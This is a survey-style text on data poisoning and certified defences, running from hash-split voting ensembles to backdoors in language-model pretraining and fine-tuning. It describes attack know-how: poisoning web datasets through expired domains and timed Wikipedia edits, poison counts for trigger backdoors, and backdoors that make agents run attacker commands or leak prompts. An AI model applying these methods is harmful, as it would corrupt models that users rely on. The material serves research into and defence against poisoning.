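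A defence based on nearest neighbours, which classifies an image by the labels of similar training images, had certified robustness to more poisons than Deep Partition Aggregation when low clean accuracy was acceptable. If the conjecture is right, that defence must contain a learner that needs less data. The researchers used its nearest-neighbour rule and hand-designed image features as the base model of a hash-split ensemble. The ensemble's guarantees came close to those of the nearest-neighbour defence.

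### Splitting by time or by feature

Two further methods from 2023 split the training data differently, so that the attacker's budget is no longer measured in examples. Temporal Aggregation, by Wang and Feizi, uses the dates on which examples arrived. Suppose a defender trains one model on each month of a year's data. An attack that lasts a few days falls within at most two months, so it affects at most two of the twelve models, however many poisoned examples the attacker inserts. If the defender can assume that the attack began recently, the models trained on older data are clean. The guarantee requires dates that an attacker can't forge, and the method suits tasks where old data are still useful.

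Feature Partition Aggregation, by Hammoudeh and Lowd, trains every model on all the examples but only some of their features. If a medical record has 100 measurements and each of 20 models sees a different five, a faulty or compromised instrument that corrupts one measurement in every record affects only one vote. This is still true if the instrument also corrupts that measurement in the test input, a case that certificates based on splitting the examples don't cover. The guarantee doesn't cover flipped labels, because all 20 models train on the same labels.

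## Tests of hash-split ensembles at scale and under attack, 2023 to 2025

Earlier experiments on hash-split ensembles used image sets with at most 60,000 training images and 43 classes. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi trained Deep Partition Aggregation, the basic version of these ensembles, on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels to keep the computation manageable.

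### Accuracy with a thousand classes

A single network trained on all the images classified 52.53% of the test images correctly. With 16 parts, accuracy fell to 18.29%. Each part has about 80,000 images, or 80 per class. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, each model had a similar number per class, 100, and the ensemble reached 70.16%. But 1,000 classes are much harder to tell apart than ten, particularly when many of them are breeds of dog.

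Accuracy fell less, from 97.03% to 83.17%, on an easier version of the task that counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the 100 ranked highest. An easier task takes fewer examples to learn, so its training set can be split into more parts, as the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* would predict.

With 16 parts, the ensemble can guarantee correct answers on at most 18.29% of the test images, even against a single poisoned image. It can't certify any answer against more than 8 changes, or about six per million training images. To certify against changes equal to 0.1% of the images, the defender would need at least 2,562 parts of 500 images each, so every model would lack examples of at least half the classes.

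Splitting can speed up training, because each model has less data to fit and can be smaller. Making every layer a quarter as wide, for example, reduces the multiplications in a layer to about a sixteenth. With narrower base models, Wang and Feizi cut the training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9. Prediction became slower, though, which may well matter more for a service that trains a model once and then answers millions of requests.

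### Backdoors and the number of poisons per model

Wang and Feizi also planted backdoors in the ImageNet data and compared the attack success rate with and without the defence:

| Trigger | Poisons | Share of the training set | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 32 | 0.0025% | 70.27% | 22.51% |
| Large | 128 | 0.01% | 95.04% | 83.50% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 0.1% | 67.36% | 0.35% |

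An ensemble of 16 parts can be certified against at most 8 poisons, so the proof does not cover attacks that use 32 or more. Any protection the ensemble gave against them is an experimental result.

The hash split reduces the number of poisons per model but leaves their share of the training data roughly unchanged, so it wouldn't help if an attack's success depended only on that share. With 16 parts, 32 poisons come to two per model, 128 to eight and 1,281 to about 80. Wang and Feizi suggest that splitting helps because an attack may need some absolute number of poisons in a model's training set, an effect they call poisoning overfitting. A network can fit two triggered images by memorising them as individual exceptions, and the trigger then has no effect on other images. With more poisons, the network is more likely to learn the trigger itself.

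*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the harm done by examples inserted into one part of the training set in an indiscriminate attack depends on the learning task in that part.

But the number of poisons per model can't be the whole explanation. The trigger worked 70.27% of the time on a single network trained with 32 poisons, and 83.50% of the time on the ensemble, which had about eight per model. Eight poisons among 80,000 images therefore seem to have more effect than 32 among 1.28 million, so the share of poisoned images matters too. The vote may also help the attacker. When models are often wrong, the votes of those that haven't learned the trigger scatter over many of the 1,000 classes, and the attacker's label can win even if only a minority of the models have learned it.

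The one-pixel trigger is much harder to learn. The single network needed 1,281 poisons to reach about the same success rate as it did with 32 large-trigger poisons. In the ensemble, 80 poisons per model were apparently too few, and the success rate of 0.35% is close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. But each base model also learned from less data and was less accurate overall, so it may have missed the pixel for the same reason it missed genuine features. Varying the number of poisons in a part while keeping its size fixed would help to separate these explanations. Whether the number of poisons or their share of the training data matters more also became an important question for language models.

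The results for the large trigger are the safer guide to how much protection a defender can expect, because the attacker chooses the trigger. With that trigger, little protection remained at 128 poisons, or one image in 10,000. The one-pixel result is relevant when the attacker has to keep the trigger inconspicuous.

### An attacker who knows the hash

When the hash adds up pixel values, raising one value by 1 moves an image to the next part, so an attacker who knows the rule can put each poisoned image in any part without visibly changing it. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because the proof already assumes the worst placement.

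Knowing the hash helps an attacker who exceeds the certified budget. Suppose each model must see eight poisons to learn a trigger, and the attacker wants a majority of 16 votes. An attacker who knows the hash can place eight poisons in each of nine parts, for a total of 72. If the attacker doesn't know the hash, the poisons land at random, so some parts get more than eight and others fewer, and the attacker needs about 130 before nine parts are likely to have at least eight each.

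An ensemble of weak models is even easier to defeat. If the correct class gets five of the 16 votes on an image and no other class gets more than two, the attacker can win by switching three of those five models, which takes 24 poisons at eight per model. The accuracy lost by splitting ImageNet therefore also makes the remaining correct answers easier to overturn.

Wang and Feizi used a hash that multiplies the pixel values by random weights before adding them up, so an attacker who doesn't know the weights can't tell which part a poison will enter. In the earlier example of 50 models, 30 voted for "stop", 12 for "speed limit" and 8 for other signs. If "stop" wins ties and every poison captures its model, ten well-placed poisons change the result. With poisons that land at random, the attacker needs about 16 on average, because some land in a part that is already poisoned or whose model already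 votes for "speed limit". The benefit is greater when capturing a model takes several poisons, as in the example with 72 and 130. Random weights don't raise the certificate, and if they leak, the defender loses the extra protection but keeps the certificate.

The attacker can also insert more poisons. If every part contains enough of them, neither the hash nor the vote helps. According to Hammoudeh, adaptive attackers easily evade most defences supported only by experiments, and this warning applies to a hash-split ensemble once the attacker exceeds the certified budget.

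A defender who can't limit the number of poisons can split the data by date instead. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* introduced this method and measures an attack by its earliness (how long ago it started) and its duration. The paper also provides a benchmark that simulates continuous data collection and regular model updates, which is closer to many real services than a single fixed training set.

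### What all the votes share

If a defender builds every base model on the same pretrained network to recover the lost accuracy, the votes are no longer separate.

Suppose an attacker has poisoned the pretrained network so that it gives a certain stop sign the features of a speed-limit sign. All 16 base models receive the same misleading features and vote for "speed limit". If that class wins ties, the certificate is 8, the highest an ensemble of 16 can have. The certificate is formally correct, because eight changes to the split training set couldn't have altered the answer, but it doesn't cover this attack, which left that training set unchanged.

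Levine and Feizi avoided this problem by certifying only against false labels when their base models shared features. Other defenders have to trust the source of the pretrained network. Giving each base model a different pretrained network would separate the votes again, but only if the networks' training data didn't overlap. That would be hard to arrange with public networks, many of which were trained on the same collections of images.

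Stable predictions can also be wrong. With 16 parts, the ensemble misclassifies more than four-fifths of the ImageNet test images. If most of the models mistake a rare breed of dog for a common one, the wrong prediction can have a large certificate even without any poisoning.

Errors of this kind may fall mainly on particular groups. In *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues (2022) compared how well several defences withstood poisoning and how they treated different groups within the data. Many of the defences made models more robust but less fair, because the models did worse on some groups. Baracaldo and colleagues recommend that standard tests of defences also measure this harm.

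Hash splitting probably harms small groups for the same reason that it stops some backdoors. If 32 of the ImageNet photographs show an unusual kind of bird, each of 16 models trains on about two of them, just as it would train on about two of 32 poisons. If two poisons are too few for a model to learn a trigger, two honest photographs may also be too few for it to learn to recognise the bird.

### Splitting by suspicion instead of by hash

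A hash function spreads poisons over the parts regardless of what they look like. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) instead proposed a method that divides the training set into homogeneous groups and aims to collect the poisons in a few of them. In one test, the attacker knew the method, ran it on the clean data and then poisoned the same share of every group. The defence still succeeded in 20 of 24 settings, compared with 22 of 24 against an attacker who ignored it.

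But that attacker planned for the groups the method finds in the clean data. The defender runs the method on the poisoned data, where the poisons share a trigger, so it may put them back in the same group. An attacker who planned for the defender's run would be a harder test.

Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, used estimated risk to decide which model gets which example. They studied two-class classifiers on small tabular datasets, under an attacker who can only flip labels, for example by relabelling spam as legitimate mail so that the filter lets more spam through. They measured success by recall, which for a spam filter is the share of spam it catches.

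They used three indicators of risk, each based on a simple helper model:

- How close the example is to the boundary of a linear support vector machine.
- How far it is from its nearest neighbours with the same label, and how close to those with the other label.
- How far it is from the centre of its own class, and how close to the centre of the other class.

An example's risk is the number of indicators that flag it. The most successful version sends all the highest-risk examples to one model and divides the rest evenly among all the models, one risk level at a time. If the indicators identify the poisons correctly, most of them can influence only one vote.

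On the Spambase email dataset, a single model's recall averaged 0.804 when the attacker flipped between 2% and 11% of the labels. The risk-based split raised recall by 0.020 on average and a plain hash split by 0.014, a difference of about three of the 457 spam emails in the test set. When the attacker flipped at least 6% of the labels, the risk-based split achieved 58.5% of the gain of an ensemble built with knowledge of which labels were false, compared with 34% for the hash split. With less poisoning, the risk-based ensembles did slightly worse on average than a single undefended model.

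The results also depended heavily on the settings and the data. One version, which sent every example flagged by at least one indicator to a single model, lowered recall by 0.468. On the second dataset, which describes musk molecules, even an ensemble built with exact knowledge of which labels were false had a recall of only 0.722, compared with 0.793 for a single undefended model. Bena and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small size and to the attacks' focus on a few clusters of molecules. Moving the falsely labelled examples to one model left the others with few examples from those clusters. Their comparison with the hash split therefore uses only Spambase.

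The defender had considerable advantages in these tests. Bena and colleagues chose the indicators' thresholds separately for each of the two attacks, but a real defender wouldn't know which attack to expect. The indicators also resemble the attacks. One attack flips the labels of the examples closest to the boundary of a linear support vector machine, and one indicator measures an example's distance from that boundary. The attacker also did not adapt to the defence.

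This kind of routing also loses the certificate. The proof for a hash split requires that changing one example affects only one or two parts. But the support vector machine, the neighbours and the class centres all depend on the whole training set, so one false label can change the estimated risk of many other examples and move them to other models.

Assigning examples to models in turn can spread the change even further, as with any grouping based on list order. Suppose nine models receive 900 examples of equal risk in turn, and flipping the first example's label raises its risk. Each of the other 899 then goes to a different model, so a single flip might change all nine votes. Levine and Feizi's defence against label flips avoids this by ordering the images by their pixel values.

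Bena and colleagues don't claim a certificate, and their ensembles had only 3 to 33 models. Even with a hash split, an ensemble of 33 models could be certified against at most 16 label flips, far fewer than the roughly 163 labels that make up 6% of the Spambase training set.

A defender could combine risk-based routing with a guarantee by fixing the rule in advance, because the proof holds for any rule that assigns an example to a part using only that example. The defender would need separate trusted data, as with the sphere and slab rules, to fit the helper models and choose the thresholds. Within each risk level, the defender would assign examples by a hash instead of in turn. An inserted poison would again affect only one vote. A flipped label could affect two, since it may change the example's risk and move it to another part. All the poisons sent to the high-risk model would together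 affect at most one vote, but an attacker who knows the rule would make poisons that look harmless, and the defender would have only the ordinary certificate against those.

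## Poisoning the text that language models learn from, 2023 to 2026

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, in a very large collection of text. The text so far is the input and the next token is the label, so whoever writes a web page supplies both. An attacker who writes web text can therefore put any continuation after any opening, whereas clean-label attackers had to work around labels chosen by somebody else.

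After pretraining, a company fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of conversations so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The company can check these conversations by hand, but not the trillions of pretraining tokens from the web.

### Getting poisons into a web dataset

In 2020, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubted that attackers could place enough poisoned images in a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how people distribute large datasets and found two ways to poison them.

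Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright stop their maintainers from sharing the images. Everyone who uses such a list has to download the images again, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. Researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten lists, without serving any images, and counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

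To see what an attacker who buys expired domains could achieve, researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. They left the captions alone because such an attacker can't change them. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A second attack, which aimed to get a harmless image flagged as indecent, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

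Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because dataset builders use the copies of it that it publishes twice a month on a predictable schedule. Moderators revert much of the vandalism on the live site within minutes, but an edit made shortly before a copy is taken could be preserved in the copy even if it is soon reverted on the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, and for a median of 8.2% in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker below these figures.

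Six of the datasets have since added a hash of every image, used as a fingerprint rather than to split the data. A downloader computes the hash of each image it receives and discards the image if the hash doesn't match the published one. This stops replaced images but also discards many harmless ones. Of 3.3 million images that one dataset listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Many of the other 1.8 million had probably changed only because a website resized or compressed them. The hash also gives no protection if an image was already poisoned when the dataset's keeper first collected it. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper was first released still had no hashes.

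Carlini and colleagues also notified Wikipedia and recommended that it copy articles in random order, or hold each copy for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before publishing it. They estimated that moderators revert about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism in the copies to a fifth.

### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on pretraining gave the attacker a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would have to write 260 million tokens of poison for a model that trains on 260 billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poison samples as the training set grows.

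The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computation. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data. They used three random seeds for each of the 24 combinations, which made 72 models in total.

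The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by having the models continue ordinary texts with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is higher when tokens are less probable, and at a perplexity of 100 a typical token has a probability of about 1%. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

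The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, most consistently when the training data contained 500 of them.

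Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the larger amount of clean data. The runs with half and twice the usual data are a better test because model size stays the same, but they vary the clean data only fourfold.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. Here the backdoor switched the model's text from English to German. They varied the share of poisons from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisons the model had seen. But when a batch contained many poisons, the attack needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data, and poisons in the same batch share a single step.

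They then turned to fine-tuning, where they could vary the amount of clean data much more. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. For r poisons in a dataset of n examples, a simple formula fitted the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^r))

According to this formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisons among 1,000 examples and only about 34 among 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so this one shouldn't be used far outside the range they tested.

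GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results when fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the backdoor that makes the model switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The models still behaved normally without the trigger.

The number of poisons needed is constant only if other conditions stay the same. On GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed from 20 to 90. The order of the data also matters. Training Llama on all the poisons first, and then on enough clean data, almost removed the backdoor.

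Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a few simple backdoors and don't know whether more complex behaviour would take more poisoned examples. They also note that they didn't establish whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic safety training. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to much larger models is an extrapolation.

### Why a share can mislead the defender

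Suppose a defender's filters guarantee that poisons make up at most 0.001% of the training tokens. At 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, the average in the study, the number of documents that fit under this limit grows with the training set:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents that fit under 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
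| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

The limit would stop the gibberish attack on the smallest model, because even 100 documents failed there. On the largest model, it would let through six times as many documents as the attack needs. If the number of poisoned documents required is constant, the defender also can't weaken the attack by adding clean data. A filter that catches 99% of the poisoned documents still leaves 250 if the attacker inserts 25,000.

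A constant number does help voting ensembles, which divide the poisons among several models.

Fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) suggest that an attacker may need more poisons as the clean data grows, rather than a constant number. The experiments tested a backdoor that makes a model answer someone called Michael in German. With 500 poisons and batches of 128 examples, the backdoor weakened when clean data diluted the poisons to an average of fewer than one per batch. But 1,500 poisons kept working throughout the range tested, up to 400,000 clean examples, when an average batch contained about half a poison.

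Dilution even helped the attack in some cases. When *Homeopathic Learning* raised the share of poisons in a training set of fixed size, the rate of German answers first rose and then fell. This resembles the finding on Pythia that an attack needs more poisons if they are concentrated in the same batches.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that gives a model a hidden liking for something, such as a country. Its success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than the number. 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. None of the 11 data-level defences they tried reliably stopped it, even though some used full knowledge of the attack.

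The difference may arise because a rare trigger hardly appears in clean text, so clean examples do little to counteract the poisons. A general preference affects answers to ordinary questions, where clean examples can counteract the poisons more. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also proposes that the effect of poisoning scales differently in different regimes. A defender should therefore know both the number and the share of poisons that a defence can withstand.

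### What survives later training

Most people use a language model only after a company has fine-tuned it, so a backdoor from pretraining matters to them only if it survives. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then taught the models to imitate helpful and safe answers, and after that to prefer the better of two answers. They tested four attacks separately:

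- The model produces gibberish after a trigger. This survived, and the poisoned models responded with gibberish to up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger.
- The model repeats its prompt after a trigger, which could reveal private instructions. This survived too. In models with more than a billion parameters, it revealed more than a handwritten request did with clean models.
- The model prefers one product to another, or believes a false fact, without any trigger. Poisoned models still leaned towards the attacker's choice after fine-tuning.
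- The model complies with harmful requests after a trigger. This did not measurably survive, and the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than the clean ones.

Safety training consists largely of harmful requests with acceptable answers, so it directly counters the last attack, but it has no examples that correct gibberish after a strange phrase. This probably explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a coherent answer to a harmful request, since the models' text was often incoherent when the trigger was present. A more capable model might learn the backdoor better and keep it after safety training.

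In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors can survive safety training, especially in larger models. But they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning a pretrained model, which requires access that someone who posts on the web doesn't have.

Souly and colleagues also tried to remove their German backdoor. They trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for training that targets the unwanted behaviour. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero on Pythia. The defender in this test knew which behaviour to train against. Training Pythia further on ordinary clean text weakened the backdoor much more slowly.

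The gibberish attack needs very little poison to survive. Zhang and colleagues found that poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%. Poisoning 0.001%, or a million tokens, still had a clear effect, but poisoning 100,000 tokens did not. In the 2025 study, the attack failed with about 170,000 tokens and worked with 420,000. The thresholds in the two studies are roughly similar, although the poisoned texts differed in form.

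More harmful behaviour seems to take far more poisoned text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to get a model that acts as an agent on a user's computer to run a command chosen by an attacker. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models to use a computer. All the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of which were poisoned.

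With a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for a 600-million-parameter model. All three had trained on the same amount of poison, so the larger models seem to have retained more of what they learned from it. With an unusual phrase as the trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was only 10.5%.

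Hu and colleagues reduced the amount of poison only for the weaker trigger. In a single run at each level, success fell from 20.0% with 0.1% poisoned data (about 500,000 documents) to 1.4% with 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The attack rarely worked at the lower level, even with ten times as many poisoned documents as in the 250-document study. The figure of 250 therefore can't be applied to every kind of backdoor.

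As in earlier backdoor experiments, poisoned and clean models did about equally well on ordinary tests. Hu and colleagues recommend controls on what the agent does, such as asking a person to confirm risky commands or running them in an isolated environment. These controls don't depend on finding the poisons or the trigger.

### Medical misinformation

A falsehood that a model learns in training can harm every user who asks about its subject, even without a trigger in the prompt. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a text collection that many developers have used for pretraining. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation was enough to make models more likely to repeat harmful medical errors.

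False text can be a negligible share of a training set but a large share of what the set contains on one subject. If 100 documents discuss a rare drug and an attacker adds 50 that make false claims about it, a third of the documents about that drug are false. According to the study's supplement, the medical terms that appear most often in The Pile relate to depression, strokes and blood pressure, while the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. An attacker would probably find it easier to change what a model learns about one of those medicines than about the more common subjects.

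Alber and colleagues propose a defence that screens the model's answers instead of its training data. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as "insulin treats diabetes". A program compares the medical relationships in an answer with those in the graph. If the answer recommends a drug for a disease and the graph has no link showing that the drug treats the disease, the program can flag the answer.

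With this method, the defender doesn't need to know whether an error came from an attacker, an honest mistake on a website or a model hallucination. But the graph has to be accurate and current. If a new treatment is missing from it, a correct answer about that treatment looks like an error. The method also works less well for advice that depends on a patient's circumstances than for factual claims that fit into simple links.

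### Attempts outside the laboratory

All the results so far come from experiments in which researchers poisoned their own models. Real attacks are harder to study, because outsiders usually can't see a company's training data or train a comparison model without the suspected poisons.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks that used expired domains. They searched two image datasets for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the datasets were compiled. One domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was a speculator who served advertisements, and they found no sign of deliberate poisoning. They searched only for attacks through expired domains, and did so before their paper made the method widely known.

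Some artists poison their own work with Nightshade, a tool that alters a picture slightly before the artist puts it online. The aim is to make image generators that train on the picture confuse one kind of object with another. The tool's designers demonstrated this effect on models they trained themselves. Nightshade would damage a commercial model only if a company collected enough altered pictures, kept them after filtering and ended up with a model that makes the intended mistakes. The number of artists who use the tool is not evidence that this has happened.

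Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks website owners to link to pages of incorrect information so that AI companies' crawlers will collect them. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), the people behind it work in AI development and want to draw attention to the weaknesses of these systems. There are still several steps between a crawler collecting a page and a model changing. The 250-document result doesn't show that the campaign will succeed, since it concerns a backdoor with a rare trigger. Accurate text on the same subjects may offset scattered false statements, and companies can notice general errors more easily than errors that appear only with a trigger.

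The Pravda network is a large group of websites that spread pro-Russian claims. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they can repeat a claim on the day it appears, even though nothing in the model has changed. An answer that cites one of the network's pages is evidence of an effect through live search, but it doesn't show that the network has poisoned the model's training data.

A researcher testing for an effect through training would first have to switch off web search and ask the same questions again. Even then, the model could have learned the claim from another website or a news report that quoted it. The most convincing test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included the network's pages, but usually only the company that trains the model can run that test.

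## Exact certificates and voting language models, 2026

The certificate of a hash-split ensemble pessimistically assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change any base model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. Their method, EnsembleCert, computes how many false labels it takes to change each base model's vote and combines the counts into a certificate for the whole ensemble. As in Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised ensemble, the attacker can flip labels but can't insert, delete or alter images.

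### How many flips each model needs

Suppose ten models classify a road sign, and "stop" beats "speed limit" by 7 votes to 3. If "stop" wins ties, an attacker has to switch three of the seven models to "speed limit", so the old certificate is 2. Suppose also that the seven models need 8, 11, 15, 20, 24, 30 and 41 flips respectively to switch. The three that need the fewest take 8 + 11 + 15 = 34 flips, so the certificate rises to 33.

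With more than two classes, the attacker has more options. Changing a model's vote from "stop" to "speed limit" closes the gap between those two classes by two votes, while changing it to "yield" closes the gap by only one but may take fewer flips. The attacker picks at most one option per model and tries to close the gap with as few flips as possible. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items with different weights and values under a limit. It is easy to solve here because each option closes the gap by at most two, and the computation grows only with the square of the number of models.

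The calculation also only needs to check whether a rival class overtakes the original winner. If a third class ends up ahead of both, the prediction has still changed, and the calculation for that class will find an attack of the same size or smaller.

The hard part is finding the number of flips for each model. An earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred training examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a known result about neural networks with infinitely wide layers, which is that training one is equivalent to using a kernel method, a classifier that compares the test image with every training image. For a support vector machine with two classes and strong enough regularisation, the sign of this sum gives the prediction:

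output = y₁ × q₁ + y₂ × q₂ + … + yₙ × qₙ

Here yᵢ is the label of training image i, either 1 or −1, and qᵢ measures how similar that image is to the test image. In an ordinary support vector machine, the labels also affect how much weight each example gets. Strong regularisation caps the weights so low that every example reaches the cap, whatever the labels are.

If five training images contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and −2, the output is 8. Flipping the label of the image that contributes 4 lowers the output to 0, and also flipping the label of the one that contributes 3 lowers it to −6. Flipping the labels of the images with the largest contributions first is always the best attack, because no other set of the same size lowers the output further. This makes the certificate exact, so the defender knows that one flip can't change the prediction and that two can.

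For a single model, the certificate is exact for any number of classes. Certifying an ensemble requires knowing how many flips would make each model vote for each particular class, and for more than two classes the method computes only lower and upper bounds on these numbers. The bounds were nearly equal in the experiments, and the lower bounds still give a valid certificate.

### Ten parts or a thousand

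On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues trained their base models on SimCLR features, as Levine and Feizi had done. With strongly regularised regression models, splitting the training set into ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. They report a gain of up to 26.5% with a hundredth as many models. Counting votes alone cannot certify an ensemble of ten models against more than five flips.

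The comparison uses the same kind of base model on both sides, so it doesn't show that a ten-part ensemble is the best defence available. Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 ordinary networks had a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10. That median covers all test images, while the new median covers only correctly classified ones, which makes the new median look larger.

The result shows that the best number of parts depends on the base model. A strongly regularised model averages over its labels, so changing the prediction of one trained on 5,000 images takes many label flips, and splitting the data further reduces that resistance. On MNIST, the median certificate for these models fell from 356 flips with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200. With very weak regularisation, a few flips could change a model's prediction even when its part was large, and the median certificate grew almost in proportion to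 the number of parts.

Some single models did better still. A support vector machine trained on all of CIFAR-10 gave some correct answers that were certified against up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels. Counting votes can certify an ensemble of 1,000 models against at most 500. On the digits 1 and 7, a single regression model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of flips where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore ask whether splitting the data helps or harms a model that is already robust.

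Their experiments can't answer that question for the deep networks that people use in practice, because the certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The difference between a real network of width w and the kernel method shrinks slowly, roughly like ln w/√w. The network they used for CIFAR-10 also had no nonlinear activation, so it could compute only linear functions of the SimCLR features.

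The knapsack step also works with other base models, provided there is a lower limit on the number of flips each one needs. One test used ordinary linear classifiers and took the limit from Sosnin and colleagues' bounds on reachable parameters. Certified accuracy again rose substantially, but the computation was so slow that the test covered only a few parts.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues suggest extending the method to altered images, but the efficient counts this would require don't exist yet.

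### Why generated text breaks the old certificate

Certificates for language models still rely on the assumption that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote. Choosing the next token is a classification with tens of thousands of classes, so an ensemble of language models can vote on it. But Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that certifying each vote isn't enough to certify a whole answer. After each vote, all the models continue from the winning token, so a certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same. If a poisoned example changes the third token, the models choose the tenth from different preceding text, and its certificate no longer applies.

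The certificate for the text generated so far is the smallest certificate among its tokens. If the attacker's budget is no larger than that, the first token can't change. The second vote then starts from the same text, so the second token can't change either, and so on.

This guarantee is called "stability", and it is often stricter than a user needs. An answer about cleaning a kitchen can safely begin with "To" instead of "You", as long as it doesn't recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Ghitu and Wicker use "validity" for the guarantee that an attacker can't force a harmful output that the defender has named in advance.

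Suppose 100 models vote on the next word after "clean the surface with bleach and". Fifty vote for "water", 45 for "detergent" and 5 for "ammonia". Three poisons can move three votes from "water" to "detergent", which then wins by 48 to 47. Making "ammonia" win takes 29 poisons, because the attacker has to take votes from both leading words. Moving 17 votes from "water" and 12 from "detergent" leaves those words with 33 each and gives "ammonia" 34. With 28 poisons, "ammonia" would have 33 votes and the other two words 67 between them, so one of them would have at least 34.

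Targeted Partition Aggregation, the method that Ghitu and Wicker propose, computes this number for any target. The attacker's best strategy is always to take the next vote from whichever rival is ahead. If the target starts with t votes, r poisons raise it to t + r, and every rival has to end up with at most t + r − 1. The attacker therefore needs the smallest r for which

sum over all rivals of max(0, rival's votes − (t + r − 1)) ≤ r

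For r = 29, the rivals may keep 33 votes each, and the sum is 17 + 12 = 29. For r = 28, they may keep only 32 each, and the sum is 18 + 13 = 31, which is more than 28.

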